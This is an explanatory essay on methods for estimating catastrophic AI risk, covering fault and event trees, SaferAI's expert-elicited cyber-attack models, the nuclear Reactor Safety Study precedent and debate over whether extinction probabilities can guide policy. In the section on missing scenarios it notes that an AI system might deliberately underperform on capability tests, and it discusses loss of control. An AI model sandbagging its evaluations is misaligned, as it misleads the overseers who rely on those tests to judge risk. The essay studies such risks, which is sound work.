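Engineers draw a fault tree by starting with the disaster and working backwards to its causes. Touzet and colleagues give the example of an AI-enabled disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. One branch might require both that the AI produces convincing fakes and that the people checking for fakes miss them. Where the tree requires both causes, the modeller multiplies their probabilities, provided they are independent. Where either cause is enough, she works out the chance that neither happens and subtracts it from 100%. Two independent causes with a 10% chance each give a 1% chance of disaster if both are needed and 19% if either is enough. The tree also shows the smallest combinations of failures that are enough for disaster, and where a single failure is enough, that is an obvious place to add a safeguard.

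An event tree runs forwards from a starting event, such as the release of an AI system that writes very convincing fraudulent emails. It then branches according to whether criminals adopt the system, whether existing defences stop them, and whether they reach critical infrastructure. Each route through the tree ends in an outcome, and the modeller multiplies the probabilities along the route. Engineers often use event trees and fault trees together, the first to map the sequence and the second to estimate how likely each safeguard is to fail.

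A Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows from each event to the events it influences. Each event has a table giving its probability for every combination of its causes, and when the modeller learns something about one event, she can recalculate the others. The network can represent shared causes, such as an attacker's skill, which affects every step of an attack. But an event with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table with 1,024 (2¹⁰) rows, and someone has to supply the numbers. Standard networks also can't contain loops, so they don't easily represent defenders responding to attackers who then change their methods.

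### SaferAI's procedure

SaferAI's modellers first choose scenarios, each defined by an attacker, a target and a type of attack. For cyber attacks, the lists they used gave 560 possible combinations. They removed the implausible ones and kept a small set that reflected past attacks and the ways AI seemed most likely to help attackers.

They then divide each scenario into four quantities: the number of attackers, how many attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. Multiplying these gives the expected damage per year. They split the chance of success further into the steps an attacker has to complete. Smaller steps are easier to estimate and to match with a test of AI ability. But if the steps are too small, the experts may each imagine a different way of carrying them out, and the combined figure may not describe any attack that could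 happen.

The modellers next estimate all four quantities for a world in which attackers use little or no AI. They rely on historical frequencies and incident reports for this baseline, and ask a specialist to review it. In one test of the review, they secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but he was only one reviewer, and a planted error is probably easier to notice than a mistaken belief that he shares with the modellers.

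To estimate what AI adds, SaferAI uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for testing AI systems. The modellers rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and choose about five. For each task, they ask experts to suppose that it is the hardest one an AI system can solve more than nine times out of ten. The experts then estimate how likely a criminal group with that system would be to complete a given step of the attack. Their answers link benchmark results to probabilities, so when a company releases a new system, the modellers can look up its score and read off an estimate. The benchmark must still contain tasks that the best systems fail, and Wisakanto and colleagues point out that new tests can stop being hard within months.

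The experts give their estimates through the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). Each expert first makes estimates alone, then revises them after a group discussion, and the organisers combine the revised estimates. For every quantity, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and her confidence that the true value lies between them. This is meant to reduce overconfidence, and superforecasters help by questioning the experts' reasoning during the discussion. One model can take the experts up to a month of part-time work, so SaferAI has also experimented with AI-simulated experts.

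The last step is a simulation. The modellers turn each expert's answers into probability distributions. In each run, a computer draws a value for every quantity from one expert's distributions and calculates the total. Using one expert per run avoids mixing one person's pessimism about the early steps with another's optimism about the later ones. After many runs, the results show, for example, the probability that average annual damage exceeds $1 billion.

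The spread of results reflects the experts' uncertainty about average values, but not how much the damage varies from one attack to the next. Murray and colleagues say their method probably understates the risk for this reason when a few rare events cause most of the harm, and they recommend modelling such events separately. This is a serious limitation for anyone studying catastrophes, because catastrophes are events of this kind.

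### A worked example

Suppose that five criminal groups want to shut down a country's payment system, that an attack has three steps, and that a successful attack would cause £1 billion in damage. These numbers are invented.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 5 | 5 |
| Attempts per group per year | 1 | 2 |
| Chance of completing each step | 10% | 20% |
| Chance of completing all three | 0.1% | 0.8% |
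| Expected successes per year | 0.005 | 0.08 |
| Expected damage per year | £5 million | £80 million |

AI multiplies the expected damage by 16. Doubling the number of attempts accounts for a factor of two, and doubling the chance of success at each of three steps accounts for a factor of eight. A critic who doubts that AI would help with the third step can restore the original 10% for that step, which lowers the expected damage to £40 million.

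The calculation assumes that the steps are independent. But suppose the experts said 20% because they don't know how useful the AI system is. They think there is a one-in-four chance that it is very useful, in which case attackers complete each step half the time, and a three-in-four chance that it is useless, in which case they complete each step 10% of the time, as before. The average for each step is still 20%. The chance of completing all three is now

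¼ × 0.5³ + ¾ × 0.1³ = 3.2%,

which is four times as high, and the expected damage is £320 million. No expert has changed her estimate for any step.

Jackson and colleagues expect real models to have this problem, because an AI system that is good at one part of an attack is likely to be good at the others. They report that most current models assume independence and that this is rarely justified. Modellers make the assumption partly because accounting for correlations takes a lot of work. Five quantities have ten pairs that might be correlated, and ten quantities have 45.

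Murray and colleagues ask experts to avoid the error by estimating each step on the assumption that the attacker has completed the earlier ones. In the example, the correct answers would be 20%, 35% and about 46%. The figures rise because each success is evidence that the AI is useful. This is hard for someone who has been estimating for weeks, and a reviewer who saw 20% three times could not tell whether the expert had taken the earlier steps into account. Murray and colleagues also don't model some connections between the four quantities. For example, more groups would presumably try if attacks succeeded more often.

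Correlation does not always increase the risk this much. If steps and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a year of ten attempts is 7.7%. If the AI is either useful for all the steps and attempts or useless for all of them, the chance is 19%. That is two and a half times as high, rather than four times, because successes tend to occur together. Correlation reduces the risk when an attacker needs only one of several routes to work. Two independent routes with a 20% chance each give a 36% chance that at least one works, but the same uncertainty about the AI lowers this to 33%.

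### How the workshop would check a model

Jackson and colleagues describe validation as one of the least developed parts of the field. Backtesting against past cyber attacks is already difficult, and it may become harder as attackers use AI in ways that nobody records, because fewer attacks will be known to have happened without it. Modellers would then have no baseline, and might have to recruit people and compare how well they do with and without AI.

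Such experiments can also test one part of a model. Researchers already measure how much better novice hackers perform with access to an AI system, and modellers could compare the result with their estimate for the same step. Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions before studies of this kind begin. In the worked example, an experiment on the first step would strongly indicate whether the AI is useful, because people would succeed about half the time if it is and 10% of the time if it isn't. If they succeeded half the time, the chance of completing all three steps would be 12.5%. But a modeller who had assumed the steps were independent would change only the first number and arrive at 2%. Testing one step is therefore much less useful if the model has the wrong structure.

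Workshop participants also expected the field to need several models. Jackson and colleagues suggest combining them in a similar way to weather forecasters, who give more weight to models that have predicted better. Weather forecasters can set these weights because they find out every day which models were right. AI modellers could also average their models, but they would have no such record for catastrophes from which to set the weights.

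The worked example shows how the same precaution can be best under different models, even when their estimates of the risk differ. Suppose one precaution would halve the number of attempts and another would make the AI useless to attackers. The first would leave expected damage of £40 million under independence or £160 million with the correlation. The second would leave £10 million either way, so it is the better precaution under both models. But the ranking doesn't show how much to spend. If only the first precaution were available and it cost £100 million a year, it would be worth buying with the correlation but not under independence.

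Workshop participants proposed a similar test within a single model. The modeller measures how much each input contributes to the result, then checks whether the order of importance stays the same when different experts supply the numbers. A stable order suggests that the conclusions don't depend on the choice of experts, but it is little evidence that those experts are right.

Jackson and colleagues think it is more feasible to track a model's assumptions. The modellers would record the evidence for each number and their confidence in it, then watch for news that undermines it. Participants generally wanted models to be updated when such news arrives, not only on a fixed timetable. A much more capable AI system, a new kind of attack or an unexpected test result might each justify a revision. This would stop people from relying on an outdated model, but it can't show that the model was right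 in the first place.

### Missing scenarios and loss of control

The workshop warned that models with few scenarios tend to give lower bounds, which matters most when a government has set a maximum acceptable risk. If a model covers three scenarios and its total is just under the limit, the true risk may well be over it. SaferAI's scenarios lean towards attacks that have been common in the past, and within each scenario the modellers make no allowance for routes they haven't listed. SaferAI's estimates also depend on accurate tests of AI ability. If testers fail to bring out everything a system can do, or the system deliberately underperforms, every estimate that uses the scores will be too low.

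The true risk could still be lower than these totals, because the experts may have overestimated the risk from the scenarios in the model by more than the missing scenarios would add.

The method is least developed for loss of control, the danger behind many of the highest estimates of doom. People who model cyber attacks can use MITRE ATT&CK, a shared catalogue of the steps attackers take. Jackson and colleagues report that loss of control has no equivalent catalogue and no historical case to build one from. Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover loss of control, but so far they have tested it in depth only on cyber attacks. They also acknowledge that a baseline without AI makes no sense when the AI is the source of the danger.

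Researchers have tried to describe the structure of such a catastrophe. Touzet and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Barrett and Baum that used fault trees to map routes to a catastrophe caused by superintelligent AI, but without attaching numbers. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith put numbers on an argument with six premises. But modellers haven't agreed on a sequence of steps, so two groups checking each other's totals might have no shared steps to compare.

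An engineer can calculate how often a power grid will fail by dividing it into transformers, breakers and cables and looking up how often each fails. Wisakanto and colleagues see a more basic difficulty with AI, which is that nobody can yet divide a modern AI system into parts in this way, and it may fail in ways its designers never considered. They compare assessing such a system to assessing a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running. They ask assessors to give broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities, and to write down the reasoning behind each choice. These bands avoid false precision, but they can be too broad to show whether a risk is above or below a limit.

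### The nuclear precedent

The modellers often cite nuclear power as a success for their approach. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes how the work began in March 1972, when Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT, proposed to calculate the risk of a major accident by adding up the probabilities of many chains of component failures. Stephen Hanauer, his contact at the Atomic Energy Commission, was persuaded but wondered whether they dared to try it yet.

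Modelling was worth trying because the operating record was too short to show how rare core melts were. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the project when it was founded in 1975 and published the result that year as the *Reactor Safety Study*. According to the study, commercial reactors of the relevant types had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt, an accident in which the fuel overheats and melts. This record could rule out a rate above roughly one melt per 70 reactor-years, but not much more. After three years of work and about $4 million, Rasmussen's team estimated a rate of about one per 20,000 reactor-years, and nearly all of the difference between the two figures came from the model.

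The study put the uncertainty in its accident probabilities at a factor of five in either direction. Its summary compared nuclear accidents with other dangers and estimated that, with 100 plants, a person's chance of dying in a nuclear accident was one in five billion per year. Critics attacked the calculations, and in July 1977 the NRC set up an outside review under the physicist Harold Lewis. According to NRC (1979), the agency did this in response to letters from Congressman Udall.

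Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, found the method sound and recommended using it more widely. They could not tell whether the study they reviewed had put the chance of a core melt too high or too low, because they found errors in both directions. The study did not account for operators improvising during an accident, which made the risk look higher. It also dealt poorly with common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safeguards together, and this probably made the risk look lower. The reviewers were certain that the study had understated its uncertainty, but they couldn't say by how much. In *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right but that there was no way to measure whether they were.

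One of the reviewers, the physicist Frank von Hippel, was more sceptical. In a footnote, he doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that the chance of a core melt was well below the limit set by experience. AI modellers face the same problem, with even less experience to draw on.

Other reviewers were more reassuring. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* examined the Lewis review alongside earlier ones published by EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute. It concluded that the study had most likely overstated the risk, and that if it had understated the risk, it had done so by a factor of less than four. So experts who could examine the whole model still disagreed about whether its numbers were too high or too low.

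The Lewis review also weakens the claim that a model is easy to inspect. Lewis and colleagues called the study inscrutable and said readers could hardly follow a calculation from start to finish, which had made peer review very difficult. They were especially critical of the summary, which policymakers and the public read far more than any other part. The NRC's short history, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), says that it presented very low probabilities with more assurance than the data allowed. In a January 1979 statement quoted by the campaign group WISE International, the NRC said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable.

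Two months later, about half of a reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident began with a fairly ordinary fault. A valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators misunderstood what was happening. Rasmussen's team had found that routine disturbances, small leaks and human error contributed much of the risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was not giving these enough attention in its research and regulation. The Rasmussen study's ranking of dangers was therefore useful even though its estimate of the total risk was in doubt. The workshop participants hope that modelling AI risk will be useful in much the same way.

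The later record does little to settle whether the total was right. Since the study, the United States has run roughly 100 reactors for roughly 50 years, or about 5,000 reactor-years, with one core melt. At the study's estimate of one melt per 20,000 reactor-years, we would expect 0.25 melts in that time, and the chance of exactly one is 19%. At its upper limit, which is five times as high, we would expect 1.25, and the chance of exactly one is 36%. The record therefore favours the higher rate by less than two to one. This comparison is rough because the industry changed its equipment and training after Three Mile Island, so the later reactors differed somewhat from those Rasmussen's team assessed.

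We can learn more about the model's structure from the accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, when a tsunami cut off the power and three reactor cores melted. All three were boiling-water reactors, one of the two types in the study. If the reactors were independent, the chance of all three melting in the same year would be one in eight trillion at the study's rate. Rasmussen's team did not make that calculation, but Lewis and colleagues had already criticised the team's treatment of common causes, and were not convinced that earthquakes added as little to the risk as the team claimed.

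## The view that the numbers are too weak for policy

The reviewers of Rasmussen's study could not tell whether its total was too high or too low, although they had working reactors and a complete model to examine. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, think that estimates of extinction from AI have far less to support them and that governments should not base policy on them. They argued this in July 2024 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They object to a state relying on such forecasts when it restricts what people may do, but not to academics making them or companies using them.

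Narayanan and Kapoor write that if two people announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would accept the number without asking for evidence. They think people often forget to ask when the subject is AI. When Geoffrey Hinton told *Newsnight* in September 2026 that Hubinger's figure of over 10% was "not unreasonable", the presenter could respond only with a stunned "Wow", according to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*.

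### Three ways to support a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to past cases, to a theory, or to her own judgment. Insurers use past cases when they estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Choosing a different comparison group might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. Extinction from AI has no past cases this similar. People have compared it with events such as animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor think these comparisons provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

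A good theory can make up for a lack of recorded cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to threaten civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones. They know how the frequency of impacts falls as the energy rises, so they can extrapolate to the large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. This works because asteroids are a purely physical system, whereas the risk from AI depends on inventions and on how governments respond to them. No comparable theory covers either. Some researchers have tried to predict how much computing power human-level AI will need by assuming that it needs about as many computations as a brain, and by assuming a figure for the brain. Even if both assumptions are right, nobody can infer from them whether people would lose control of the AI.

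The remaining basis for an estimate is judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that participants in the 2022 tournament gave for their forecasts, and found no quantitative models of what powerful AI would do. One forecaster might imagine an AI that accidentally wipes out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster, while another might expect it to look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such speculation, but they don't think it makes a forecaster's hunch more credible than anyone else's. They also point out that the forecasts varied by a factor of at least 100, even among well-informed people who had spent months arguing.

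This argument is stronger against some estimates than others. SaferAI's models of cyber attacks combine the three kinds of support. But Narayanan and Kapoor are writing about extinction, and the modellers have the least evidence for estimating loss of control.

### Doing without numbers

Karger's point that policymakers rely on forecasts whether or not anyone writes them down also applies to critics of forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help "even if the risk is negligible", and "negligible" is itself a claim about probability. They also hinted at a figure when responding to Lina Khan, then chair of America's Federal Trade Commission, who had called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They wrote that this was about a thousand times higher than they would be comfortable calling techno-optimist, which implies a limit of around 0.015%.

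Numbers can also expose contradictions. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million. She thinks there is a 1% chance that an AI-assisted attack will shut down a national power grid, and says she would raise her estimate to one in a thousand if it did. These estimates are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already one in 100,000, ten times her estimate. If she had only called extinction "very unlikely" and said that an attack would worry her more, the contradiction would have been easy to miss.

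Another complaint in the 2024 essay is that a second tournament might produce different figures. Defenders of forecasting see such changes as useful. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, 13 days before the invasion, while newspapers published confident articles on both sides. But events near the border gave those forecasters steady evidence. If the median estimate of catastrophic AI risk doubles, it is much harder to tell whether people have learned something or merely become more frightened.

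Khan's remark also weakens the defenders' case. She gave a precise figure, 15%, which bewildered experts because they found it alarming. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that experts turn vague fears into exact numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. When that happens, Narayanan and Kapoor would rather people dropped the numbers and said plainly that they were worried.

### What a state owes the people it restricts

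A government that forbids a company to release an AI model owes people an explanation that a forecaster doesn't, because people are free to ignore a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to a principle of liberal democracy that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on open models, which anyone can download and modify. Many people and companies would lose something they value, and they don't have to accept a median forecast of 3% as a reason for the ban.

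Narayanan and Kapoor repeated the argument in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), applying it to the fight over a Californian AI safety bill. Some of the bill's opponents were companies protecting their interests. In Narayanan and Kapoor's experience, many of the scholars and other advocates who also opposed it thought the government was exceeding its authority, because its justification convinced only people who already shared its premises.

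Widespread support for a law does not answer this objection. Narayanan and Kapoor think the state owes an explanation to the people it restricts, however few they are. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who wants Congress to regulate AI more strictly, reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if this slows development. If he is right, such rules would have a democratic mandate, but the minority could still reasonably reject the belief behind them.

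The principle is hard to apply because people can also reasonably reject the belief that AI is safe. If a government leaves AI alone and a disaster follows, the victims will have borne a risk because of a belief they never accepted. No improvement in forecasting would settle whether Narayanan and Kapoor are right here. People who think governments need a stronger justification for interfering than for failing to protect people will side with them, while people who think protection is the state's first duty probably won't.

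*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, describes three features that make an intervention extraordinary and argues that a policy needs more justification the more of them it has. An extraordinary intervention may act on expected harm before anyone has demonstrated it. It may restrict people who are not directly responsible, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse. It may also bypass the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency order. A licence that every developer must obtain before releasing a model would have the first two features, and it would have all three if a president imposed it by decree.

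This position is more flexible than a ban on using risk estimates in policy. They describe America's export controls on chips as a modest intervention about which reasonable people can disagree. But they haven't withdrawn the 2024 argument, and *At a glance*, AI as Normal Technology's page of their most important essays, still lists it among the foundational ones.

### Why the estimates may be too high

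Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the errors to lean in one direction. Many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and they then work among colleagues who believe the same. Someone who thinks a technology is that powerful can rationally fear that it will go badly wrong. In the smaller AI safety community, stating a high probability of doom has become a way to show commitment. Forecasters are not neutral either, because their community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about extinction. These influences affect who ends up in the sample, though they do not mean that any particular forecaster is biased. Because so little evidence arrives to change anyone's mind, people tend to keep the opinions they started with.

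In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal describes a mistake that even an unbiased person can make. He imagines asking a friend called Ed how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. Ed knows little about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that nothing will happen, so he says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about one in 14,000, so Ed's answer is about 700 times too high. He has treated not knowing the probability as if it meant the probability was substantial. If he were guessing the population of Tanzania, common sense would limit his error, because he would know that it is between ten thousand and a billion, but he has no such lower limit when guessing a very small probability.

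A more technical argument concerns the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to whatever happened. If she said 70%, she scores ln 0.7 = −0.36 if the event occurs and ln 0.3 = −1.20 if it does not, and scores closer to zero are better. If she gave zero to something that then happens, she scores minus infinity, which no later success can offset. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that a forecaster with a wide range of estimates in mind should report one near the top.

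This is less of a distortion than it sounds. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1%, one in 10,000 or one in a million. Her best answer under the logarithmic score is the average, about 0.34%, which is well above the middle value of 0.01%. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the middle value may be closer to what we mean by her true belief. But if she faced a thousand risks with this same uncertainty, she should expect three or four of the disasters to happen, so 0.34% is the right figure for making decisions. The example does show that almost all of a reported number can come from one possibility that the forecaster only partly believes.

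There are also reasons to expect underestimates. titotal mentions that people tend to assume the future will resemble the present and want to avoid distressing information. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge such reasons but find them less persuasive, and set them aside because the people who want restrictions in the current debate are the ones citing high estimates.

### Would a track record expose the exaggeration?

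Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that forecasters could systematically exaggerate small risks without their records showing it. Two forecasters, F and G, answer long lists of questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know every true probability. F always reports it. G does too, except that she never goes below 1%, so she answers 1% even when the true probability is one in a million. F is therefore the better forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each would have to answer around a hundred million questions for F to have a 95% chance of scoring better under the logarithmic score, and around a trillion under the Brier score.

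Let ε be G's minimum, here 0.01. The two forecasters behave differently on only a fraction ε of questions, and on those F's expected advantage under the logarithmic score is itself roughly proportional to ε. Averaged over all questions, his lead is therefore proportional to ε², while luck makes each forecaster's score vary by far more. The number of questions needed to see the lead through the luck grows as 1/ε⁴, which is a hundred million. (They leave out the constants. Including them would raise the figure to about two billion.)

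The number is enormous because F and G answer different questions. F might get many questions that are close to a coin toss, on which even a perfect forecaster scores badly, while G gets easier ones. If F and G answer the same questions, their scores are identical whenever the true probability is 1% or more, so this luck cancels out.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't make the calculation for this case, but it is short. When the true probability p is below ε, F usually gains a little because the event doesn't happen and he gave it the lower probability. Occasionally it does happen, and he loses more. His expected gain on such a question is approximately

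p ln(p/ε) + ε − p.

Averaging this over all questions, including those on which the two agree, gives a lead of ε²/4, or 0.000025 per question. The standard deviation of the difference on a single question is about ε/2, or 0.005, and for an average over N questions it is 0.005/√N. For a 95% chance that F is ahead, his lead has to be about 1.645 times this standard deviation, so

N ≈ (1.645 × 2/ε)² ≈ 108,000.

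This formula assumes that the total difference follows a bell curve, which is slightly wrong because only about five of the events with probabilities below 1% would happen, and those five have a large effect on the result. Allowing for this, 108,000 questions give F about a 93% chance of being ahead. A 95% chance takes about 140,000 questions, around one seven-hundredth of a hundred million. The reduction is even larger for the Brier score, which needs roughly 100,000 questions instead of a trillion.

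Most of these questions are also unnecessary, because only about 1,400 of the 140,000 have true probabilities below 1% and the rest can't distinguish between the forecasters. A checker can find the useful ones without knowing the true probabilities, since they are the questions to which G assigns 1% and F assigns less. Answering 1,400 questions is still far more than the 2022 tournament had managed by mid-2025, when 38 had been resolved, but a large forecasting project could do it.

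A cruder test needs even fewer events. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and her probabilities are right, there is only about a 5% chance that none of them happens. A record in which none happened is therefore evidence that her probabilities were too high, and we can use it to identify someone who says 1% about everything improbable. Smaller probabilities are much harder to check. Showing with the same confidence that one in 10,000 is too high would take 30,000 events, none of which happened.

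The thought experiment therefore doesn't show that exaggeration is undetectable. Narayanan and Kapoor also raise a more serious obstacle, which is that the test would have to use other rare events. They imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Her record wouldn't make anyone believe her. Likewise, a good record on floods and plane crashes might be little evidence that a forecaster is accurate about AI.

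A forecaster's record on other rare events might still help in judging an estimate for AI. If Ed says 5% about everything he doesn't understand, a checker can find this out from his forecasts about volcanoes and discount his estimate for AI. Someone who inflates small probabilities on one subject plausibly does so on others. But a good record on other rare events would show only that a forecaster doesn't have this habit, not that her estimate for AI was right.

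### The chance that the argument is wrong

A model can't calculate the probability that the model itself is mistaken. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that any forecaster who allows for this possibility, as she should, ends up with a guess. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, had already given the problem a formula when they examined fears that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument behind an estimate is sound. An expert report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The overall probability is

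P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. A careful reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. Multiplying these gives one in a million, so her overall estimate should be about a thousand times the report's. Her one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite research estimating that, if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones, they would retract between 0.1% and 1% of their papers, and many flawed papers never need retracting.

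The formula affects confident predictions of doom just as much. Yampolskiy's estimate is 99.99%, which leaves a one in 10,000 chance of avoiding doom. Someone who is 90% sure that his argument is sound, and who would otherwise put the risk at 5%, should arrive at about 90.5%, which leaves a chance of nearly one in ten. The same doubts would barely change an estimate of 10%, lowering it to 9.5%.

Very low estimates for AI have the same weakness. Someone who thinks the risk would be 1% if her reasons for optimism failed must be at least 98.5% sure of those reasons to keep her total estimate below 0.015%, the figure Narayanan and Kapoor seem to have in mind for techno-optimists. That is a lot of confidence in any theory about a technology changing this quickly. But the superforecasters' low figures did not come from a single argument. The tournament asked for their overall beliefs, so they may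 already have allowed for being wrong.

Ord and colleagues suggest looking for a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If each of two independent arguments has a 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only 1%. Independent arguments about AI risk are hard to find, because many of them share an assumption about how capable the systems will become. The formula also doesn't provide P(X | not A), the risk if the argument fails. Someone has to estimate that by judgment, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the final number still includes a guess. But even if their criticisms discredit the high estimates, they don't justify treating zero as the default.

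### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on people who cite high estimates because those people are the ones demanding restrictions. Both writers would want a low estimate examined just as carefully if someone used it to justify restricting people.

The philosopher Huw Price instead puts the burden of proof on people who want to set the danger aside. They have to show that it is extremely unlikely, while those who want it investigated have to show very little. The title of Price (2023), *Big Bang, Low Bar*, is his slogan for the idea that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. An emergency department treats many people with chest pain who turn out to be healthy, because missing a heart attack is much worse than wasting a bed. Using commercial flying as a very crude guide, Price suggests that the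 acceptable risk of extinction is at most one in ten million.

Price uses criminal trials as an example of the opposite arrangement. Courts require the prosecution to prove its case because convicting an innocent person is a serious mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor reason similarly about AI and think the state, like a prosecutor, should have to justify its restrictions. Both sides therefore agree that the burden of proof should fall on whoever risks the worse error, but they disagree about whether needlessly restricting AI is worse than failing to guard against a catastrophe.

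They are also talking about different decisions. Price wants people to take the risk seriously, and criticises the journal *Nature* for dismissing it in an editorial. Narayanan told Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, that existential threats are valid things to worry about and that he is glad people are researching them. If Price's argument succeeds, governments should investigate the risk, but justifying a ban would take further argument.

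Price considers the objection that his principle would let anyone block anything by inventing a terrible enough disaster. He replies that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. This won't persuade Narayanan and Kapoor, who think those probabilities have no foundation. His better reply is that decision-makers often have only imprecise and disputed probabilities, and have to use them whenever doing nothing is also a choice.

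A rough probability can be enough to decide a policy, as an invented example shows. Suppose a rule would cost £10 billion and halve the chance that AI kills 800 million people, and that a government values each life at £1 million. The rule is worth its cost if the chance of the disaster is above 0.0025%. The government only needs to know whether the chance is above that threshold, so it doesn't need to choose between 2% and 12%. Every median for an AI catastrophe in the 2022 tournament was above 0.0025%, even the superforecasters' figure for 2030.

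The weakest assumption in this example is that the rule would halve the risk. If it were equally likely to halve the risk or to increase it by half, the expected benefit would be zero whatever the chance of disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor think policies that limit who can have powerful AI are in fact this uncertain. Such limits might help to contain a superintelligence, but they would also concentrate power and leave society dependent on a few companies and their defences. A better estimate of the chance of extinction wouldn't settle whether such a policy makes things better or worse.

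But this uncertainty applies to their own advice too. In 2024 they wrote that restricting AI development was likely to increase existential risk. A reader commented on the essay that if nobody can estimate these risks, nobody can be confident in that claim either. The reader agreed that policies should help even if the risk is negligible, but asked whether they should also help if it is high.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since argued for resilience, by which they mean preparing society to withstand harm instead of trying to predict it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they contrast this with "the false comfort of prediction". Most of what they propose would pass the reader's test. Whether or not superintelligence is coming, governments can fund research on risks, protect whistleblowers, screen orders for synthetic DNA and strengthen hospitals' computer systems.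 People whose estimates of the probability of doom differ by a factor of a thousand could support all of these measures.

Their remaining proposals are not neutral in this way. In 2025 they also recommended promoting open models and making AI widely available to defenders, and admitted that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to pursue these policies cautiously for now and be ready to change course. That is reasonable if a superintelligence is sufficiently unlikely or would give plenty of warning, so the advice depends on the kind of judgment they say is too weak for policy. They could reply that promoting open models restricts nobody and so needs less justification. That would answer the objection about legitimacy, but the policy could still be a mistake.

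*AI is not normal technology* finds a similar problem in their broader view. It argues that they jump from the claim that AI's effects will arrive gradually to the claim that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. If so, they reject reference classes for extinction while relying on a reference class of their own, inventions such as electricity. The two uses differ somewhat, since there are many past cases of businesses adopting a new technology slowly and none of machines causing extinction. Still, the comparison with earlier inventions is useful only if AI continues to resemble them.

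Narayanan now states this condition explicitly. In a July lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he said that their framework is correct unless and until there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called on the industry to slow down. His first reason was how fast AI had advanced since roughly the summer. People can check this kind of argument against events without agreeing on a probability of doom.

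Narayanan and Kapoor have always accepted forecasts of AI milestones, because people can see whether they come true and forecasters can build a record. But they worry that the milestones are often defined in ways that are too easy to satisfy. In 2024, Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it mattered little, because the question defined intelligence by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. A forecast of recursive self-improvement would be much more useful to a government deciding whether to keep following their advice, if someone could define it well enough for both sides to recognise it.

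## The view that framing is part of the risk itself

Narayanan and Kapoor object that estimates of extinction risk rest on too little evidence. An older tradition in the social sciences holds that evidence alone could never produce such an estimate, because nobody can state a risk without first deciding which losses matter. People with different values may therefore disagree about the size of a risk without either side being wrong.

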